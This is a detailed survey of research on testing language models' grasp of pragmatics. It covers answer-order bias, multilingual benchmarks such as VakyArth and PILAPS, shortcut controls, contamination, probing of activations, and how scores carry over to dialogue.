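SD is the standard deviation across letters, which is 0 when the model uses all of them equally. Many studies report a single bias score such as SD(*f*), but this can give the same value to a strong letter preference that affects few questions and a mild one that affects many. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions and answers A on 55% of those, while another flips on 60% and answers A on 35% of those. If the rest of each model's flipped answers are spread evenly over the other letters, both models have an SD(*f*) of about 0.035.

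Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. On tests with at least three options, they moved all the correct answers to the same letter, and a model's accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 percentage points between the best letter and the worst. In 15.4% of comparisons between two models, the order of the options affected which one scored higher. Less accurate models flipped much more often, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate.

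One common remedy estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides this preference out. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the 16.7-point difference to 9.6 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another common remedy asks each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This reduced the difference to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer rose by 6.2 points.

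For newer commercial models, researchers also have to check how often the answer changes when the question doesn't. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models the same knowledge questions twice in one order and once in each of three other orders, allowing only a one-letter reply. These are the shares of answers that differed between two attempts:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
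| Same order | 1.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Different orders | 1.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when the same question was repeated. Without the repeated question, a researcher might have attributed all of the changes to the order.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the answer options had a similarly small effect on accuracy on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, with only five answers changing between right and wrong. For DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, a small model, 308 answers changed between right and wrong, but the changes nearly cancelled out and accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 57.5%. Many of these changes were probably random, since the small model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions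 when Ku asked each one five times.

Telling GPT-5 to reply with only a letter also made little difference, because it could still reason before replying. When Ku switched the reasoning off, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.5%. This suggests that for such models, reasoning before answering matters more than the answer format.

Neither study tested pragmatics, and GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on the LSAT questions. Order could matter more on a harder test, since less accurate models change their answers more often when the options are reordered. Rotating the options also can't fix a question whose correct answer stands out by its content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which models saw only the answer options for 400 legal questions. Moving the correct answer to each position in turn kept average accuracy within about two percentage points of its level in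 the original order.

### Three formats in four Indian languages

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests pragmatics in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam with 578 items in three formats. The items cover deixis, speech acts, implicature, social pragmatics (such as kinship terms and politeness rules) and coherence, which here means choosing a sentence that fits a paragraph. Some are multiple-choice questions with four options. Others are natural language inference (NLI) questions with the labels "follows", "contradiction" and "neither". The remaining 204 require translation into English.

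Four native speakers, one for each language, wrote the items from scratch. The whole team reviewed the items and removed any that a reader could answer from surface clues. Most items include some English, as conversation often does. The models received all text in Latin letters, starting with three worked examples, and wrote out their answers.

In one Hindi question, a customer in a clothes shop asks for *beech wala*, "the middle one". According to the answer key, this is the suit with the middle price, 5,000 rupees. Several models, including Gemma, chose a suit costing 3,000 rupees. The researchers attribute this to the models following the order in which the suits were mentioned in the conversation. In a real shop, "the middle one" might also mean the suit hanging between the other two.

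Another difficulty is the word *kal*, which can mean either "yesterday" or "tomorrow". On Monday, someone says, "Kal mera interview hai" ("My interview is tomorrow"), and on Tuesday someone asks how it went. Llama, Command-A and Gemma failed to work out the timing. When a speaker said on a Friday that an exam was "next week on Monday", models also mistakenly placed it seven days later instead of three.

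In one example, a woman answers an invitation with "Dekhte hain, try karungi" ("Let's see, I'll try"). Models predicted that she would come, but native speakers recognize the reply as a polite refusal.

The table gives each model's average across the four languages and five phenomena, weighting each combination equally. COMET is a program that scores translations against human ones, and higher scores are better.

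| Model | Multiple choice | NLI | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Sarvam-105B | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Command-A-111B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

Every model did better on multiple choice than on NLI in every language. Singh and colleagues suggest that the four options act as a scaffold, because recognizing the right interpretation is easier than inferring it without help. Guessing doesn't explain the gap, since Gemma's scores after correcting for guessing are 0.81 on multiple choice and only 0.15 on NLI. Gemma did best overall, although it is much smaller than Sarvam and Command-A and, unlike Sarvam, has no special training in Indian languages.

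The uneven mix of correct labels is a more serious problem. The correct label is "contradiction" for 57.5% of the NLI questions, so a program that always gave this label would beat every model's average. The models tended to answer "follows" instead. When the correct label was "contradiction", they answered "follows" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1% of the time. When the correct label was "follows", they were right 78.8% of the time. The same models could have scored much higher with a different mix of labels.

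The researchers deliberately included many contradictions because a model that takes figurative language literally will often answer "follows" for a false statement. They see the models' errors as evidence of literal reading, but a general tendency to answer "follows" would produce the same errors. A statement such as "B is not coming" after the picnic exchange could help distinguish the two explanations. A model that reads literally would answer "neither", while a model that favoured "follows" would answer correctly even if it did not understand B.

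Some of the answer keys are also debatable. In a Punjabi item, a father tells his son that he has told him "100 times" not to play ball in the house. The statement to judge is that he has already said so 99 times. The keyed answer is "contradiction", because the father is exaggerating. But exaggerating doesn't rule out any particular number, so "neither" is at least as defensible.

In another item, an aunt tells a younger relative, "You look quite thin." The models must judge the statement that she was mocking the relative's health. The answer key is again "contradiction", because elders conventionally say this out of concern. The main text reports that all five models took the remark as mockery, but in the detailed results only Llama did, and the other four answered "neither". "Neither" is a reasonable answer for a reader who can't hear the aunt's tone. The prompt names the three labels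 but doesn't define them, and the study gives no scores for native speakers who hadn't worked on the test.

The formats also contain different questions, so the NLI questions may simply be harder. Each combination of language, phenomenon and format has about nine questions on average, so the individual results are very uncertain. A model that gets eight out of nine right has an accuracy of 0.89, but the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.98.

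Answer options may still help models find the right interpretation. The models that Hu and Levy tested also did better when they could compare two sentences, and the sentences were the same in both formats. Options could help by drawing a model's attention to an interpretation it would otherwise have missed, or by letting it eliminate the others without understanding the speaker. *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a test of idioms and proverbs, acknowledges the second possibility and therefore uses two kinds of wrong explanation, one of which changes only a single detail of the correct one.

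A better comparison would use the same remarks and interpretations in every format. For "Dekhte hain, try karungi", researchers could ask a model to choose among four interpretations, to judge separately whether each one is right, and to explain the remark in its own words. If the model chose "refusal" from the four interpretations but rejected it when judging it separately, the presence of the other options would clearly have affected its answer.

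The multiple-choice errors are better evidence of literal reading. When models answered wrongly on questions with an obvious literal distractor, they picked it 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers try to make the literal option tempting, and models might prefer it for other reasons, such as shared words.

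Not all the errors were literal interpretations. In a Tamil item, a mother tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", a conventional way of inviting them to stay and eat. Two models answered that she was telling them to wash their hands. The other three answered that she was telling them to go home and eat, which correctly links the remark to food but misses the invitation.

The script also affected accuracy, which rose from 70.6% to 76.5% when the researchers repeated the multiple-choice questions in each language's own script instead of Latin letters. The effect varied widely. Qwen gained 23 percentage points in Malayalam but did slightly worse in Punjabi, and Command-A's Hindi score stayed the same. The researchers had chosen Latin letters because many people in South Asia use them for informal typing, so the lower scores may be closer to what those users would experience.

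The models ranked differently again on translation. Qwen had the highest NLI average but the lowest translation score. In Malayalam, Sarvam averaged 0.80 on multiple choice but only 0.36 on translation. Average translation scores were higher for Hindi (0.77) and Punjabi (0.72) than for Tamil (0.67) and Malayalam (0.62). Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in the amount of training text.

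COMET can also miss errors that reverse a speaker's meaning. In one Malayalam item, someone at the back gate of a station tells a friend, "Don't come here; stay where you are." Qwen translated the first part as "Come here". The translation scored 0.78 on COMET, but the human rater gave it 1 out of 5. In a Punjabi item, Sarvam used the correct dictionary translation of a word for the day after tomorrow but did not account for the day on which the speaker had used it. This translation scored 0.86 on COMET, and the rater gave it 2.

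One native speaker per language rated 416 translations in all by how well they preserved the intended meaning. The automatic metric COMET ranked the translations in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The researchers report that agreement was weakest for implicature and deixis, but the differences between phenomena were small, and their other correlation measure was lowest for speech acts. COMET can therefore show roughly which translations are better, but a person still has to check whether a particular translation preserves the intended meaning.

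## Do models draw the inference or find a shortcut?

A model can correctly choose "B is not coming" without working out what B meant. It may have learned that people who mention exams are usually turning something down, or it may rule out the other options because they are all odd.

Such associations aren't wrong in themselves, since people also rely on knowing that exams get in the way of picnics. An association becomes a shortcut when a model keeps following it even when the speaker means something else.

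### Common shortcuts

| Shortcut | What a model would do on the picnic item | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Choose the option that shares the most words with the story | Test a program that only compares words |
| An option that stands out | Choose the longest option, or the only one with a careful tone | Show the options alone |
| A stock meaning | Treat "I have an exam" as a refusal in any situation | Remove the story |
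| A habit from other tests | Rule out the literal option because it is always wrong | Change a fact so that the literal option is right |
| Memory | Recall the published item and its answer | Write new items |

A system can score fairly well on a pragmatics test just by comparing words. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a program that compared words by their similarity in meaning, with no pragmatic reasoning, did better on one measure than 15 of the 21 model results.

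Differences in style can give away even more. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models recognize sarcasm in captioned images. A classifier that saw only the captions got 99.6% of the items right, partly because the sarcastic captions came from social media and a language model had written the others. Pairing each sarcastic caption with a non-sarcastic one didn't help, since the classifier got both captions right in 99.3% of pairs. But it had trained on captions from the same collection, so its score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the tested models used it. To check whether they did, the researchers edited individual captions while keeping the image and the correct answer the same.

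### A pair with opposite answers

Changing the story so that the answer reverses catches several shortcuts at once. Here is an item whose two versions differ by a single word:

> There is a picnic in the park tomorrow, and there are exams at the college. A is counting how many people to expect at the **picnic / college** and asks B, "Are you coming?" B replies, "I have an exam."

B is not coming if the word is "picnic", but is coming if it is "college". The answer options stay the same: "B is coming", "B is not coming", "B is only telling A about B's timetable" and "B wants help with revision". In a third version, A isn't counting anyone and asks, "What are you doing tomorrow?", so the timetable option is correct.

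| Method | "Picnic" | "College" | "What are you doing tomorrow?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what B means | Right | Right | Right |
| Treat exams as refusals | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always choose the literal option | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Never choose the literal option, otherwise guess | Right 1 time in 3 | Right 1 time in 3 | Wrong |
| Repeat the remembered answer to the picnic item | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

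A model using any of these shortcuts would get at least one of the three items wrong, and a model guessing at random would get all three right only once in 64 attempts. A model could still pass by learning that people with exams go to colleges and not to picnics. A person would use similar knowledge, so researchers need many such sets about different situations.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke built their talent-show items in a similar way. They kept the answer options the same but changed Betsy's reply, which made a different option correct. In one version, she means her reply literally.

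### Seven phenomena in 2022

Hu and colleagues removed and scrambled the stories in their items to see how much models relied on them. Their test covers seven phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Example | Correct answer | Loss of accuracy without the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | A father whose children are fighting in the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here" | He does not want to listen to them | Largest |
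| Deceit | Henry switches off the TV, picks up a textbook and tells his mother that he has been reading | He wants to avoid trouble for not studying | Large |
| Maxims | Jane answers a question about a man by praising the latte | She does not want to discuss him | Large |
| Indirect speech | Nate's wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" | She wants him to take it out | Smaller |
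| Metaphor | "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" | They buy stocks in the hope of future profit | Smaller |
| Humour | An attendant offers to cut Martha's pie into four or eight pieces | "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet" | Not tested |
| Coherence | "Mary's exam was about to start. Her palms were sweaty." | The sentences form a coherent story | Not tested |

The researchers compared seven models with 374 people from an earlier experiment. They showed the models each item five times with the options in random order. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, whose size was not public.

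The three smallest models did no better than chance. Text-davinci-002 and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL beat chance on all seven phenomena and came close to human performance on some. Accuracy rose sharply above a billion parameters, but training mattered too, since Flan-T5 XL outscored another model of the same size.

Models did worst on humour, irony and conversational maxims. Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Hu and colleagues note that all three involve defying a listener's expectations, and suggest that models may not represent those expectations. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Park and colleagues found that even small models tested in 2026 score nearly as well as people on the same items.

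When people answered wrongly, they usually chose the literal option. Text-davinci-002 showed the same pattern but chose the literal option more often than people did. Two smaller models chose the literal option more often than the correct one, while GPT-2 spread its choices almost evenly. When text-davinci-002 got a joke wrong, it chose the funny distractor, such as the attendant squirting whipped cream in Martha's face, more often than endings that weren't funny.

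Hu and colleagues then removed the stories, leaving only the speaker's words, the question and the options. They gave these items to 30 new participants and the three best models. People and models lost the most accuracy on the same phenomena. The comparison with people is needed because a model can answer correctly without the story and still not be using a shortcut. For example, a reader can work out roughly what the squirrels in the metaphor stand for without knowing where Andrew works.

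In another version, the researchers scrambled the order of the sentences or words in the story. The models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. In one item, Dan breaks his mother's vase and says that the dog did it. With the words in random order, a reader can no longer tell who broke what, but "vase", "breaks" and "mother's" remain. The answer options are not scrambled, and the correct one is that Dan doesn't want his mother to be angry about the vase. A model could choose it from the vocabulary and a general idea of how children behave. The models may have done worse on metaphor because scrambling the words also broke up the speaker's sentence, which had stayed whole when the researchers removed the story. Nobody tested people on the scrambled items, and they might also have solved some of them.

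Finally, the larger models tended to find the same items hard as people did, especially for indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor.

Hu and colleagues conclude from these similarities only that models may use similar linguistic cues to people, not that they interpret speakers as people do. They leave two explanations open. Models may rely on simple patterns in the words, in which case people might also do so more than researchers had thought. Or models may have learned to represent roughly what others believe and want, because this helps them predict text.

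The similarity between model and human errors does little to show whether models draw the inference or find a shortcut. The design of the answer options may explain it, as it may explain the literal errors in the test of four Indian languages. A system that only eliminated the silly options would be left with the correct and literal ones, so its mistakes would resemble human ones.

The effect of removing the story is also weak evidence of inference. "It is so pleasant here" gives no sign of irony without the fighting children, so any system that used the story at all would do worse without it. The overlap between the items that people and models find hard is more informative. But some stories state a character's feelings outright, as in "Sarah becomes angry", which would help both a person thinking about Sarah and a program that has linked "angry" with sarcasm. Distinguishing inference from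 this shortcut would require items in which the emotional words suggest one answer and the situation suggests another.

### Fourteen tasks in 2024

Sravanthi and colleagues released PUB in January 2024. It has about 28,000 multiple-choice items in 14 tasks. The team wrote or labelled 6,100 of the items and adapted the rest from existing datasets, including Circa, GRICE and IMPPRES.

Three people each answered 100 items from every task, giving 4,200 answers in all. They were fluent English speakers who had graduated from a technical university, and the researchers describe their scores as ordinary performance rather than an expert standard. The nine models were T5, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and six versions of Llama 2. Each model's published result is its best from several ways of asking and scoring. The people saw only one format, so the comparison favours the models.

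The researchers also measured how closely people's answers matched the key and the answers of Llama 2 70B. They used the phi coefficient, which is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for complete disagreement:

| Task | Items | People and key | People and Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer direct or indirect? | 2,500 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| What does an indirect answer mean? | 2,500 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
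| The same, with the implied meaning spelled out | 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| What does the last reply in a conversation imply? | 2,000 | – | – |
| Does the second speaker agree? | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Is the second speaker agreeing or being sarcastic? | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| What does a figurative sentence mean? | 1,770 | – | – |
| The same, with a helpful hint | 1,770 | – | – |
| The same, with a contrastive hint | 1,770 | – | – |
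| Implicature, as natural language inference | 2,100 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Presupposition, as natural language inference | 1,800 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Does a speaker in a conversation assume this? | 2,500 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Deixis | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Metonymy | 1,100 | – | – |

The three tasks about figurative sentences contain the clearest test for a shortcut. The model chooses between two interpretations of a sentence such as "The ex-slave tasted freedom shortly before she died." A helpful hint explains the correct interpretation and usually shares words with it. A contrastive hint explains both interpretations, in this case: tasting something means experiencing it, while dying before getting something means never experiencing it.

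Switching from the helpful hint to the contrastive one lowered the models' accuracy by about 20 points on average (elsewhere the paper gives 25), while people's accuracy changed by one point. With the contrastive hint, Llama 2 70B decided that the woman had died just before gaining her freedom. The hint contains everything needed to reject that answer, but it also contains the words "die before". The shared wording may not explain the whole drop, because the contrastive hint is also more complicated, but people handled the extra complexity easily.

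Models above 13 billion parameters did about 13 points worse on sarcasm than on agreement, while people did about equally well on both. The two tasks use the same figurative sentences. In the agreement task, the first speaker uses figurative language and the second agrees or disagrees. In the sarcasm task, the second speaker says something like "True" and continues figuratively. When one speaker called a book a quick, entertaining read and the other replied, "True, reading the book is a fun little jog," Llama 2 70B mistook the reply for sarcasm. It often made this mistake with sincere replies but recognized sarcastic ones, which suggests that it tends to treat figurative agreement as insincere. A model with that tendency would score well on a test containing only sarcastic replies.

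Sravanthi and colleagues conclude from the phi coefficients that models and people make different mistakes. Low coefficients alone don't establish this, because a less accurate model will disagree with people more often whatever kind of mistakes it makes. On a task with two options, if a model's errors are unrelated to people's, then

φ(people, model) = φ(people, key) × φ(model, key)

For sarcasm, this formula gives the published 0.34 if the model's coefficient with the key was about 0.36, equivalent to getting roughly 68% of a balanced set right. Poor accuracy could therefore explain the low match. The task in which the implied meaning is spelled out supports the conclusion better, because the model was about as accurate as people on it. If both had a coefficient of 0.75 with the key, unrelated errors would give about 0.57, close to the published 0.55. The formula is only approximate for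 this task because it has five options.

On the presupposition task, which tests speakers' assumptions, people by contrast matched the model almost as well (0.33) as they matched the key (0.35). If people's errors and the model's were unrelated, the model would have had to match the key almost perfectly, but even the best model was about 15 points behind people. So people and the model must often have departed from the key in the same way, which raises doubts about the key.

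The deixis task has a similar problem. If the items were balanced and people erred equally in both directions, a coefficient of 0.69 would correspond to about 84% correct, well below the 97.5% that people scored on GRICE's questions in the original study. Sravanthi and colleagues argue that poor results on deixis show that models lack pragmatic ability rather than knowledge, because deixis needs little knowledge of the world. But most of the questions involve keeping track of objects in rooms, so a poor score could instead reflect difficulty with tracking.

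Other mistakes by Llama 2 70B resemble word association. Someone who was asked whether they had made dinner plans answered, "I have reservations at the new French place," and the model chose "yes, but with some conditions". The other meaning of "reservations" may have misled it. The model did better overall than people on metonymy, because people failed on references they didn't know.

### Controls on newer models

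Recent models still do surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three knowledge tests, with and without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the items in a school science test right without seeing the questions. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 comparisons when models saw the full item, but in only 15 when they saw the options alone.

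Some of the models' methods for answering without the question were shallow. In one item, the options for demonstrating an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the item wrong. But models also worked out the missing question. On the science test, a model's guess at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it chose the right answer, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question isn't always a sign of a flaw in the model or the test.

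The same could happen with pragmatics items. The options in the latte item mention a topic that Leslie has raised, a man she saw, and the best latte in town. A reader who hasn't seen Jane's reply can guess from these that Leslie asked about the man and Jane changed the subject. That takes some skill, but it doesn't require interpreting the reply.

For implicature, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues ran a similar control in 2026 by removing the context or the speaker's words. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the speaker instead. Claude, GPT and Gemini models followed instructions that sometimes left out a detail. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, expected them to fill it in from the context. With Literal Lisa, filling it in was often a mistake, and the models received feedback about this. The table shows how often they filled it in:

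| | Pragmatic Pia | Literal Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 98% | 79% |
| Claude | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 70% |

A listener who adapted fully to Lisa would have stopped filling in the missing details. GPT and Gemini filled them in somewhat less often, and Claude didn't change at all. Yet all three reported less certainty with Lisa when a detail was missing, so Claude distinguished between the speakers in its certainty ratings but not in its choices.

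### Old items in new training data

A model's training text may include test items and their answers, which researchers call contamination. The most widely used collections have been public for years:

| Items | Published | Later studies that used them |
|---|---|---|
| George and Mamidi's yes-or-no exchanges | 2020 | Ruis and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Park and colleagues |
| Circa | 2020 | PUB, Kou and colleagues |
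| IMPPRES | 2020 | PUB |
| GRICE | 2021 | PUB |
| Hu and colleagues' items | 2022 | Tsvilodub and colleagues, Park and colleagues |
| PUB | 2024 | Park and colleagues (metonymy) |

In 2026, Cao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on items that also came mostly from earlier collections. Their Chinese adaptations were new text, but a model that had memorized an English item might still recognize the story.

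Hu and colleagues queried text-davinci-002 on 11 October 2022, when the experiment that supplied their items was still unpublished. Memorization is therefore less likely to explain that model's score than a 2026 model's score on the same items. Some of the material was not new, though. The joke about cutting a pie into four pieces is a version of an old pizza joke often credited to the baseball player Yogi Berra.

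Researchers can check for memorized items by hiding one wrong option and asking a model to supply it. If the model writes "The man who Leslie saw makes unbelievable lattes", it has almost certainly seen the item before. A model may still remember the right answer even if it can't reproduce the hidden option.

New items are a better control, but they have to be as hard as the old ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 published items and 80% on 100 new ones, while people score 88% and 86%. The new items are slightly harder for people, which leaves eight points of the model's ten-point drop unexplained. The standard error of the model's drop is about five points, so this would be only weak evidence of contamination. The new items also have to stay private, at least until testing ends.

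### What written reasoning adds

A model's written reasoning can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in its answer. If Gemini writes that the engine is the only thing not found in a kitchen, researchers know what to change in the item. But a model could also write "B is busy, so B can't come to the picnic" and choose the same answer even when the context changes and A is counting people at the college.

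Balepur and colleagues checked whether their models' reasoning was informative. The models mostly gave the same answer whether or not they reasoned first, GPT-5 could predict over 90% of the answers from the reasoning, and the reasoning referred to clues planted in the answer options. The researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence, since it can be consistent with an answer without having produced it.

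Researchers can also compare a model's reasoning with its behaviour. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes asking the same question with and without a hint to see whether the answer probabilities change. If they do, the reasoning should mention the hint. The same method could be used with PUB's contrastive hints to test whether a model that followed the misleading words also wrote that it had.

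### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict something about the text from these numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used activations from the 12th layer of Llama 3 8B to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A model may therefore have information about the right answer even when it gives a wrong one.

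In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used probes to study what people want when they share something they have made. The messages came in pairs with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one message, the sender first says that they are proud of it and don't usually share their work, while in the other they first ask for blunt criticism. The messages covered 60 objects, with eight wordings of each wish.

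Kwon trained the probe on seven of the wordings and tested it on the eighth. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. A program that used only the words scored 48%, about chance, so the probe relied on more than vocabulary. Probes also worked on five other open models from three more families.

In a harder version, the sender never states the wish but says that the object is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going in their portfolio. This version is closer to implicature. The probes were right 87% to 95% of the time, but the program that used only words scored 65%, so part of the answer could be predicted from vocabulary alone.

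Qwen2.5-3B often failed to use this information. When senders wanted recognition, 35% of its replies offered feedback anyway. Kwon then added a pattern related to the probe's to the activations at a later layer, and the share of replies that respected the sender's wish rose from 65% to 98%. Telling the model about the wish raised the share to 93%, but telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Only three of the six models had a clear problem to begin with.

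A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Kwon's intervention is stronger evidence because it changes the replies. But in the two Qwen models with the problem, it also suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly asked for. In a separate test, a probe could tell whether senders wanted support or practical help, but adding the pattern worked no better than adding random ones. The models are also small and date from 2024, and outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models.

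The pair about the picnic and the college would allow a more direct test. Researchers could run both versions and copy some activations from the "college" version into the "picnic" one. If the model's answer changed to "B is coming", and the same method worked for pairs with different vocabulary, they would have found information that the model uses to interpret replies like B's. They would still need to test the model on new items to find out whether it uses that information correctly in unfamiliar situations.

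## Do good scores carry over to dialogue, other languages and the model's own replies?

A model that recognizes B's refusal in a short English test item could still miss it in a longer conversation or in Chinese. It could also pick "B is not coming" from a list of options but then write a reply telling B where to find the picnic.

### From short stories to television dialogue

Cao and colleagues built PILAPS partly to find out whether scores on purpose-written items carry over to dialogue. Its 1,886 English and Chinese items cover eight phenomena. Each language has 165 short written scenarios from the collection used for Hu and colleagues' test, 718 yes-or-no exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used, and 60 items from television dialogue.

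Humour, irony and broken maxims appear in both the scenarios and the television dialogue. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on these three. Guessing would score about 23%.

| | English scenarios | English dialogue | Chinese scenarios | Chinese dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 87 | 96 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86 | 71 | 85 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 51 | 75 | 59 |
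| Qwen3-8B | 55 | 39 | 58 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 41 | 50 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 | 41 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44 | 35 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46 | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| Native speakers | – | 77 | – | 83 |

Every model's average score was lower on the dialogue in both languages, but scores did not fall on every phenomenon. DeepSeek's score on English irony rose from 80% to 85%. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing on the Chinese dialogue, and chose the right Chinese punchline only 10% of the time. Four other models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters and including a small Gemma 4, scored between 29% and 33% on the English dialogue and between 15% and 29% on the Chinese.

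Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better, averaging 97% across all seven kinds of English scenario. On the English dialogue, it scored 78% on humour (native speakers averaged 66%), 95% on irony (85%) and 87% on maxims (79%). In Chinese, it scored higher than native speakers on humour and irony and one point lower on maxims.

These leads amount to only a few items. Each language has just 20 items per phenomenon, so one item is worth five percentage points. In English, Gemini leads by about two and a half items on humour, two on irony and one and a half on maxims. The human averages come from ten students per language, whom the researchers told to give their first natural interpretation and not to revisit their answers.

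Gemini may also have recognized some of the jokes, since transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* are online and the items keep the show's wording. In one item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, and Daniel tells him to look on the bright side. Jake asks what that is, and the correct reply is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." A person who has never seen the episode has to guess which line the writers chose. When the native speakers missed a punchline, they mostly picked an ending the researchers had classed as unrelated, perhaps because they found it funnier.

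It is harder to tell how much of the drop from scenarios to dialogue comes from the dialogue itself. The scenarios are older and models may have trained on them, whereas Cao and colleagues wrote new distractors for the television items. Their native speakers did not answer the scenarios, so there is no human drop to compare with the models'. People averaged 86% on Hu and colleagues' items in the PragReST study, which suggests that the dialogue is somewhat harder for people too, although that figure covers more phenomena. The published sample dialogues are only three or four lines long, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

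Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues made a similar comparison, with human scores for both sets of conversations. People recognized 91% of the implicatures in made-up conversations and 78% of those in naturally occurring ones. The best model on the made-up conversations, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%, and the best on the naturally occurring ones, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. The gap between people and models grew from 10 points to 18, even though this comparison uses the best model for each set. For most of the models tested so far, then, a good score on tidy written items overstates how well they will do on dialogue. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept most of its score on the television scenes, but nobody has published results on these scenes for models released since September 2026.

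### Literal errors and reasoning prompts

On the scenarios, 79% of the models' English errors and 66% of their Chinese errors were literal interpretations. On the television dialogue, literal interpretations fell to 52% of errors in English and 47% in Chinese, and models more often chose an answer that only shared a topic with the scene.

Cao and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to literal interpretations of dialogue than people are. These are the shares of errors that were literal:

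| | English: models | English: people | Chinese: models | Chinese: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Maxims | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

The differences on English irony and maxims are modest. The difference on Chinese irony is very large, but the ten Chinese speakers made only 20 errors on irony, three of them literal. Weaker models also make most of the mistakes, so they dominate the pooled figures. Gemini made 18 errors on the Chinese dialogue across three wordings of the instructions, and on average 17% of them were literal.

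The researchers then tried two ways of prompting a model to reason before answering. In one, they told it to think step by step. In the other, called Theory-of-Mind prompting, they asked it about the speaker's thoughts, feelings or intentions. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and want. With both prompts, the model wrote its reasoning, received the item again with that reasoning attached, and then picked an answer.

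Prompting models to think step by step helped most with the yes-or-no exchanges, where it raised average accuracy by 4.5 points. On the television dialogue, it lowered the English average by 1.3 points and raised the Chinese one by 1.6. A prompt asking about the speaker's mind raised the English average by 3.3 points and the Chinese one by 5.9, although its benefit was not reliably larger on dialogue than elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B improved with both prompts, while Gemini, which had little room to improve, did slightly worse with both.

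The share of errors that were literal rose by up to four percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and fell by up to six when the prompt asked about the speaker's mind. But the most successful wording of the second prompt asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning of what is said". When these items include a literal option, it is always wrong, so the prompt hints at which option to avoid. It might do harm in ordinary conversation, where people often mean exactly what they say.

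Cao and colleagues also switched off or minimized the built-in reasoning of the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models to keep it from interfering with the comparison. People who use these models with reasoning on may therefore see different results, though not necessarily better ones. Kou and colleagues cite results in which Qwen3-8B recognized 42% of naturally occurring implicatures without reasoning and 38% with up to 512 tokens of it.

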